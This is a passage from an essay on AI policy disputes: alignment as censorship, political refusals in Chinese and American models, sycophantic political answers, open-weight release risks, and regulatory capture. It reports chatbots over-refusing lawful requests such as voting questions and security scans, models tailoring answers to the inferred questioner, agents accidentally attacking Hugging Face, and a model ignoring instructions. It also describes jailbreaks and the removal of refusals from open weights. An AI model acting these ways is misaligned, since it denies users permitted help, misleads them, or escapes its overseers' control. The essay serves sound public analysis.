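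The Yi-large case supports the argument less than it appears to, because a censor can scan text for keywords without alignment research. The Grok case is better evidence because Musk could steer the model only clumsily, and a more precise technique might have let him change its politics without the embarrassment.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They cite suicides linked to chatbots, the help criminals could get from an unrestricted model, and the greater damage a badly aligned system could do when it acts on its own. They ask for disclosure to independent auditors, tests for suppressed information that work without the company's cooperation, and competition between models. They also set out, but do not adopt, a libertarian case for stopping the research: Microsoft does not check every Word document for harmful content, so it is unclear why an AI company should. On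 this view, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits) are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the software people in repressive countries use to get around internet blocks.

### The claim that all alignment is censorship

Mona Wang, who researches online censorship, and Kerem Göksel, a language-model engineer, go further and equate alignment with censorship in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an essay for the newsletter Reboot. They define censorship as the deliberate suppression of content in an information system by a state or a corporation. They apply this definition to filtering training data, later training, system prompts and the filters around a chatbot. They consider "alignment" a flattering brand name that directs attention to models that grow too powerful and users who misuse them, and away from the companies that make the models and the states that pressure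 those companies.

They wrote soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and they feared chatbot behavior that would please few conservatives, such as refusing urgent questions about abortion or scolding a parent who asks for advice about a queer child. They also cite a real case from the months before the 2024 presidential election, when OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures, such as registration and postal ballots.

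Wang and Göksel expect language models to be more restrictive than social media, partly for legal reasons. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But AI companies say they produce content rather than host it, which helps them against copyright claims but may leave them liable for whatever their models write. A cautious lawyer would then advise them to block more than they need to. In Wang and Göksel's example, Instagram users can freely illustrate lock-picking, while ChatGPT declined to explain it.

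The definition is too broad to support the conclusion that readers may draw from it. It covers a company that keeps pirated novels out of its training data. Wang and Göksel accept that censorship is not always objectionable, and that a model needs further training before its output is much use. They still need a way to tell bad restrictions from good ones, and calling a restriction censorship does not provide one. The definition also does not fit research on whether a model deceives its supervisors, which need not keep any information from readers. Wang and Göksel call the debate about existential risk a distraction. Still, their complaint about missing scrutiny is fair, because someone decided that ChatGPT should not explain how to register to vote, and users had no way to appeal.

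### Political filtering in Chinese models

China is the clearest example of a state using these tools to restrict speech. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

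In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models each of 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time, with the highest rate coming from an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2. Some answers were worse than a refusal, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

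Censors have already removed material from Chinese training data, which could explain part of the gap. If this were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more than where the developer was based, but it mattered less. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain it either. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. These findings are consistent with companies restricting their models to satisfy the regulator, although Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove it.

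Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a sharper test on newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, some about expressing an opinion and others about organising people. Each request had three versions, for a total of 216 prompts, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The Chinese model Kimi supplied an organising plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the request named Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

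The table gives the percentage of requests that each group of models refused in English.

| Models | About China | About a foreign country | About an invented place | Organising others | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese models refused more than half of the requests to organise people, even when the activity supported the government. Political scientists had earlier found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. In Chinese, they tended to deflect instead, for example with vague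 or heavily qualified answers. Deflections made up 23% of their political replies in Chinese, against 2% in English, so a tester who counted only outright refusals would miss many of them.

American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, although no Chinese regulator approves them. This may reflect caution about people who could be arrested, or a pattern learned from text about China. Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether any of the restrictions came from the training data, later training or a filter. The two studies establish that Chinese models treat politics much as a Chinese censor would, but the evidence linking this to alignment techniques comes mainly from journalists' reports on the regulator's lists of prompts to refuse.

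### The order against "woke AI"

The US government has presented itself as an opponent of political tuning. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its examples of models that fall short include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a model that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

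A government creates an obvious problem when it defines neutrality by naming one ideology it dislikes. The order counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and people disagree politically about how much truth each concept contains. Andrew Hall of Stanford objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to measure ideological bias or avoid sliding into government censorship.

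The demands are modest in practice. A developer may build in an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it, and a vendor can meet that condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask which outputs the filters block and whether the company changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies need not apply the contract terms to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models before use. The guidance lapses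 after two years unless the office renews it.

Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the guidance as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and hardly affects existing contracts. As a transparency rule, it is surprisingly close to what Wang and Göksel asked for, at least for one very large customer.

The order differs a good deal from the Chinese rules. It covers what the government buys, and a buyer is entitled to preferences. It also states that Washington should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. Still, Ball and Hackemann list the administration's pressure on companies among state attempts to influence models. They also note that a company may find it cheaper to apply the rules of its strictest customer or country to everyone than to maintain several versions. If that happened with federal contracts, the order would affect people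 who have never dealt with a federal agency.

Republicans in Congress accuse other officials of censorship. A Senate Commerce Committee document says that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, became a censor of social media under President Biden, and warns that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" have now turned to AI. In June 2026 Representative Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act. According to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), a release from her office, the bill would let citizens sue federal employees who "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI company to suppress or alter output because of its viewpoint. The release cites as evidence a December 2024 House subcommittee report alleging that the Biden administration had funded AI censorship tools and coerced developers.

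These complaints are about pressure over lawful opinions. They apply to government testing for weapons or hacking risks only if an official uses the tests as a pretext for such pressure. Read literally, Hageman's bill might also apply to an official who presses a company to make its model less "woke", although her office cites Trump's order with approval.

### Where political slant comes from

Conservative complaints about slant have some empirical support. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Participants rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced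 the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

But a model's slant may depend on who it infers is asking, rather than being a fixed opinion that a company has installed. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left on each. On 500 of the most partisan survey questions, 70% to 77% of each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. When the researchers began the same questions by stating that the person asking was a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When they described the person as a progressive Democrat, the answers moved only slightly further left. When asked what the ordinary, unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

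The models apparently respond to questionnaires as if a left-leaning academic were asking, and give the answers that person would like. This is a real fault, and training on human preferences may well encourage it, since raters like to be agreed with. But it is nearly the opposite of what a censor needs, because a censor wants everyone to get the same answer and these models give conservative answers to conservatives.

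Researchers have not settled why language models lean progressive. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes the lean mainly to training data that contains a great deal of progressive Western writing, but this is an untested interpretation. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones. The companies' later training may contribute to the lean, or the two groups may differ in some other way.

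If the data is even partly responsible, removing a company's alignment training would not leave a neutral model. The best evidence is *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in Nature. In it, an open-weight model became more favourable to China's leaders and institutions after additional training on text from media coordinated by the Chinese state. The study also found that commercial models gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. A government can thus influence foreign models by filling the internet with its own material, without changing their alignment training. A developer who wanted to undo the effect would probably have to use the kind of training that Wang and Göksel call censorship.

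### Silencing people and steering models

Libertarians may also object to the word "censorship". A company that trains its model to decline a request has not stopped anyone from speaking, publishing or looking elsewhere. Pan and Xu use the word narrowly, for restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. By that definition, China's political filters are censorship, while Anthropic's reluctance to write an insulting joke is a product decision, though possibly a poor one.

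The purpose of a refusal also matters, though it is harder to observe. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes refusals meant to protect users from refusals that shape political debate. It proposes detecting the latter by removing the political details from a request and checking whether the model becomes more willing to answer. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping place names. Such tests cannot establish a company's motives, but they can show whether a model refuses too readily in general or mainly when a request concerns a particular government.

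A few companies do choose the values of the most capable models, but whether their choices bind anyone else depends on the alternatives. American users can switch between companies with noticeably different politics, or download one of the thousands of uncensored models that hobbyists have made. Chinese users have had far less choice since their government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Ball and Hackemann themselves treat variety as a remedy because they think no single model will ever be neutral. But there may be less variety than there seems to be, because new models can inherit old restrictions. Wang and Göksel point out that developers train new models on the output of earlier ones, which is how open models picked up ChatGPT's refusals.

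People's dependence on chatbots for information is also easy to overstate. Ball and Hackemann cite a Reuters survey of six countries, which found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% of respondents in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and that looking for information was the most common purpose. Use grew quickly, but most of those people presumably still read newspapers and used search engines.

### The complaint from alignment researchers

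Many alignment researchers dislike being blamed for how chatbots behave. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Paul Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to make models extremely conservative and inoffensive, and that people frustrated with such models might turn against alignment as a whole. Stephen Casper, another alignment researcher, quoted the warning and agreed with it. A filter that hides a harmful answer doesn't make the model less capable of producing it, so researchers who fear losing control of AI think it solves very little. Companies could reduce the confusion by admitting when a restriction exists to protect them from lawsuits.

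The field is partly responsible for the confusion. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds at least three aims under that name: doing a task reliably, showing good social judgement, and never taking control from humans. Progress on one can set back another. Someone could therefore reject a company's social judgement and still want its models to be incapable of taking control from humans. But Casper did not accept that long-term safety work is separate from work on present-day products, and their shared history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports him.

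The researchers' defence also does not refute the dual-use argument's opening claim, and may even strengthen it. If they succeed in the strict sense, a model will do exactly what its developer intends, without the side effects that embarrassed Musk, and a censor could hardly have a better tool. Protection against censorship would then have to come from outside the technique, through competition, disclosure and limits on what governments may demand.

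The argument's weakest step is its last, that better alignment means better control over speech. This is true where a state can both dictate the values and shut out rival models, as China largely does. In the United States, the order on "woke AI" applies only to federal purchases, and anyone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can use another, so the step does not yet hold there. A law from either party that imposed the same principles on every model sold to the public would remove much of the difference between the two countries.

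## The dispute over whether releasing model weights adds danger

Models that anyone can download provide much of the variety that protects users from any one company's choices. Many safety researchers nevertheless want developers to keep the most capable models closed. Open-source developers have heard warnings against releasing models since 2019, and many of them think the first was a false alarm.

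### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a news story or a piece of fiction with unusual fluency. Laboratories then usually published their models, but OpenAI kept the full version back, citing fears of fake news, impersonation and spam, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People came to call this approach staged release.

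The delay did little to stop others from building the same thing. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, and they thought anyone could do the same for about $50,000 in computing time. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy in June but decided against publishing it. He later co-founded EleutherAI, which trained some of the first large open models. After that, he campaigned to stop companies from building superhuman AI.

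Newspapers had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. When developers finally got access to it, they found that its text became incoherent after a few paragraphs. In 2020 OpenAI offered the much larger GPT-3 only as a paid service, and sceptics noticed that withholding the weights as a precaution had also become profitable. Many of them have discounted AI companies' claims of danger ever since.

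However, GPT-2 is weak evidence about later models. OpenAI had admitted it was unsure of the risk and had presented the delay partly as an experiment in how to publish. The nine-month delay did little harm to other researchers, and the lack of misuse afterwards does not show what OpenAI should have expected beforehand.

### What changes when the weights are public

Safety researchers worry most that a developer who releases weights gives up every later chance to correct a mistake. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ways the owner of a closed model can respond to misuse: detecting it, banning the user, improving the safeguards or withdrawing the model. A developer can do none of this once strangers have copied the weights onto machines that nobody monitors, and the makers of uncensored models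 routinely train away any remaining refusals. Researchers have tried to build weights that resist such tampering, but a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every attack, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

The same loss of control is an advantage to users, because a developer who cannot recall a dangerous model also cannot recall a useful one. AISI acknowledges the benefits that hobbyists look for, such as privacy and a model that no provider can change. It adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires the weights.

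Defenders may need open weights too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face asked closed models about the incident, their security filters blocked the questions, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused when the writer's team requested a security scan.

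These complaints are partly about clumsy filters, which companies can improve. OpenAI and Anthropic already let organisations register for access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, but a company under attack may not have time to register.

### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a broader case against restriction in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and perhaps licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard noted that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

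Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. If a regulator demands that guarantee anyway, a company has to keep the weights to itself and sell a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Its staff can still use the full model, retrain it, and build better models with its help. If AI becomes as powerful as safety researchers expect, these few people will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. To get the same advantage, some rivals will spend the $100 million or so that Howard thought a model would cost, and others will steal the weights through bribery or blackmail, so the rule would leave the technology with the rich and the unscrupulous.

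Howard also thought a government could enforce such a rule only by extreme means. Models are trained on the same chips that gaming computers use, and volunteers could pool them over the internet, so a regulator would have to monitor everyone's computers. He preferred to regulate how people use models. People would be liable for harm they cause with a model, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would protect obvious targets such as chemical laboratories.

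The argument is strong because it accepts the safety researchers' own premise that the more powerful AI becomes, the more it matters who holds it. But it also depends on wide access helping defenders at least as much as attackers. Howard supports this with the record of open-source software, where many people find and repair flaws. That record is less reassuring about disease, because a software company can send out a repair within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

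Howard claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that claim, since it was an accident at the kind of company the white paper wanted to regulate. Howard could reply that OpenAI was using its agents once it had connected them to a network, but then much of the work inside a laboratory would count as use, and a regulator of use would have to inspect laboratories too.

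Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The text may be identical to an ordinary business email. The harm lies in the link and the sender's purpose, and the model has access to neither, but an email service can check the link. They argue that a model's safety depends on where and how people use it, and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

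This argument is convincing for phishing, where a criminal must still get past other people's defences after using the model. It applies less to alignment in the strict sense. A model that tends to deceive its supervisors will have that tendency on every computer that runs it, although the damage will still depend on what the computer is connected to.

### How to calculate marginal risk

Kapoor, Narayanan and many co-authors gave this side of the debate a method for assessing risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. Researchers therefore have to establish how serious a threat already was, and how well existing defences handled it, before attributing any harm to an open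 model.

In its simplest form this is a subtraction, with an allowance for the good that defenders do with the same weights:

net marginal risk = (expected harm with the release − expected harm without it) − harm that defenders prevent by using the weights

Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the loss when one does.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into the computers of small clinics. With existing tools, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. After a developer releases a new model's weights, attempts rise to 1,100 and the success rate to 6%, which would raise the harm to $132 million. But the clinics' security firms use the same model to repair flaws, stopping 20% of the attacks that would have succeeded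 and saving $26.4 million. The release adds $32 million of harm and prevents $26.4 million, for a net cost of $5.6 million a year.

The table shows what happens when one input at a time goes up or down by half. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Input changed | Added harm | Prevented by defenders | Net marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 26.4 | +5.6 |
| Loss per attack is $3 million instead of $2 million | 48.0 | 39.6 | +8.4 |
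| Success rate without the release is 2.5% instead of 5% | 82.0 | 26.4 | +55.6 |
| Success rate with the release is 9% instead of 6% | 98.0 | 39.6 | +58.4 |
| Defenders stop 30% of attacks instead of 20% | 32.0 | 39.6 | −7.6 |

The answer depends mostly on the two success rates, because the added harm is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If criminals were already succeeding often, the release changes little. A study that doesn't measure how people do without the model leaves one of these rates unknown, however frightening its results. The defenders' share also matters, since a modest increase in it makes the release a net benefit. The loss per attack affects the size of the result but not whether it is a net harm or a net benefit. It still matters greatly when a single success could kill millions of people, because then even a tiny net increase in successful attacks is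 intolerable.

The method can mislead when developers apply it to one release after another. Each new model becomes part of the existing technology that people compare the next one to, so ten releases could each add very little danger but together add a lot.

The researchers who promote the idea of marginal risk accept that it is not always low. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, another of the paper's authors, called AI-generated images of child sexual abuse a "very concrete harm" and said that many came from open models such as Stable Diffusion. Police officers trying to rescue children now have to work out which images show a real child, and the number of officers has not grown to match.

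### The evidence on biological weapons

In 2023 the most alarming argument for keeping weights closed was that a model might help someone start a pandemic. Researchers at MIT asked students without scientific training to question chatbots for an hour and reported that the answers could help a would-be attacker. A second group, including some of the same researchers, then tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed and reached a similar conclusion.

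On 2 November 2023, a writer using the name 1a3orn attacked this research in a LessWrong post called *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn had checked every citation on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper that argued against releasing some future models, and thought that none of them supported the paper's conclusion well. Many led back to the classroom exercise, which had no control group of people using only the internet. The best of the others were Anthropic's statements about tests whose data outsiders could not see. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had paid for almost all the papers that 1a3orn considered bad. 1a3orn accused the funder of supporting work that would reach the same answer regardless of the facts.

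One reply is that no test of a 2023 model could refute the policy paper's claim, because the passage quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers to models "likely to be developed in the near future". Another is that secrecy is harder to avoid in biology than in most fields, because publishing exactly what a model revealed could help someone who wants to do harm. But neither reply justifies the missing control group, since a team can compare two groups and publish only the scores.

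RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. Neither found that those with the model did significantly better, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. OpenAI's experiment had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. Those who could use GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but in such small groups the difference could have been due to chance. The Princeton researchers who had run a workshop on openness with Stanford were firmer, reporting "very little evidence" that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones or ordinary tools (Princeton Engineering, 2024).

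Newer tests give mixed evidence. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. A model that outscores specialists at troubleshooting can provide information that a search engine does not readily supply.

A person who knows what to do may still fail to do it, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Only 5.2% of those with language models finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the estimated effect of having a model on a typical task ranged from a modest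 disadvantage to more than double the success rate.

1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023. The later trial is the best evidence so far that models do not turn novices into virologists, but it tested the models of mid-2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and anyone can now download models about as capable as those tested. The trial also does not show how much a model would help someone who already has laboratory training.

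### GLM-5.3

By 2026 the argument had moved largely to hacking, which researchers can test in simulated networks without endangering anyone. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because of how good it thought the model was at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model on Hugging Face, Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during the later rounds of training. Vetted security partners helped test the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with hardly any restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, observed that the release "lent both sides credibility".

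In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic had first reported this ability in April in its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it then gave only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The researchers wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, but they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

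Critics have reason to be suspicious of Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but others confirm that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had already judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. In tests by the security company Irregular, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Alignment researchers have a separate worry, because the model repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests.

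The comparison of safeguards is weak evidence about the danger of open weights as such. Even if Z.ai had trained its model to refuse as reliably as Claude, someone with the weights could still have removed the refusals. The figures are fair grounds for criticizing Z.ai's level of care, and they matter for people who use the model through an online service and cannot retrain it.

A study from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, comes closer to real conditions. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six recent versions of Firefox that they tried. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 spent on preparation and early tests. No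 safeguard stopped them. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since fixed a flaw that the most recent attacks relied on. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers deliver fixes faster, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders.

These tests establish what the model can do, but none measures marginal risk, which also depends on what criminals could do before, how many will now try, and how much defenders gain. In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, Uren (2026) argued in a Lawfare newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. If he was right, GLM-5.3 added less risk than a comparison with the models of 2025 would suggest.

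In early autumn the writer Nathan Lambert, who had welcomed OpenAI's return to open releases in 2025, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have sped up an existing trend. He said GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect, and that those who predicted a disaster were about to be proved wrong.

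This prediction looked weaker in October, when a rush of critical flaws came to light in widely used software and people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He also quoted a podcast host's April warning that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and he still considered that warning exaggerated.

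The events of October are hard to interpret. Defenders disclose flaws when they find them, so a surge of disclosures may mean that AI is helping people repair the internet as well as attack it. Lambert saw busy emergency response teams as a good sign. We would learn more from a count of successful attacks, with some indication of which models the attackers used.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure would reduce. It also says restrictions require "confident evidence". Most countries treat new general-purpose technology this way, and GPT-2 would not have been restricted under this standard. But confident evidence about GLM-5.3 was always likely to come after August, when nobody could withdraw the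 weights. People who fear irreversible harm will want at least some evidence before release, so the quality of pre-release tests matters greatly to both sides.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests. The difference in scores is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI noted in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

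Estimates of how far open models trail in hacking vary more. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks and also let them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 20-hour attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI's earlier tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025 found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, and Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI.

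| Tester | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The last row seems to conflict with Anthropic's report. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore be less capable at hacking than the comparison with Mythos implies, even though both can build a complete attack. Closed models also improved sharply in April, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

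The lower cost of open-weight models narrows the practical difference. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was much less capable on these attacks, but someone could run it about seventy times for the cost of one attempt with Claude.

Safety researchers and their critics can both use a gap of this size to support their case. AISI sees it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix the flaws they find before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An open-source developer can answer that a company that keeps its weights closed delays the danger by about half a year and permanently gives up the benefits of release. That is a fair point if another company will release a similar model anyway, as Z.ai did. A rule that bound every leading developer would give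 defenders more time, but it would have to cover Chinese companies too.

According to the *Media Monitor* summary, many experts favour staged release as a compromise, in which models start closed and become more accessible as developers gain confidence in their safety. OpenAI took almost nine months to complete this process for GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, while Z.ai took two weeks for GLM-5.3.

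## Safety legislation and the charge of regulatory capture

Only a law could make every leading developer wait before releasing a dangerous model. American legislators have tried to write such laws since 2023, and critics often say that the big AI companies want such laws because they would hurt smaller rivals. This charge of regulatory capture is easier to check than most claims about motives, because people can read the bills and companies usually put their views of them in writing.

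### Bootleggers and Baptists

People who make this accusation often retell an example from Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, about laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported the laws because they made money from a day each week without legal competition.

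Bruce Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition in the United States. In 1976 he had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared he might get rid of some. He concluded that firms often want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while the public sees only its public-interest purpose. Regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone because they are easy to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. His oldest example is the London weavers who secured a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth must match the London dimensions.

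Yandle's model explains how a rule wins support, but not whether the rule is good. Alcohol did real damage, regardless of who profited from the Sunday laws. Yandle also observed that removing a regulation, like imposing one, helps some people and burdens others, so it is fair to ask who profits on both sides. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

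The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described people who sincerely feared AI as Baptists (Andreessen, 2023) and those who took advantage of the hysteria as bootleggers (SiliconANGLE, 2023). By bootleggers he chiefly meant the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023) protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. On a podcast, he described the barrier as "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" and a series of compliance checklists (Fortune, 2023), which a large company can afford much more easily than a new one.

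Andreessen had some evidence. The month before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry. OpenAI did say that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should be exempt from such requirements, but it would have had some influence over where that threshold was set.

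Open-source advocates soon made the same charge. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries wrote of "regulatory capture disguised as safety" and compared the warnings about open AI to Microsoft's earlier attacks on Linux, the free operating system that now runs most of the internet. He thought most people who wanted restrictions meant well, which makes them Baptists in Yandle's terms, but he believed they had allied themselves with companies that wanted laws to shield them from competition.

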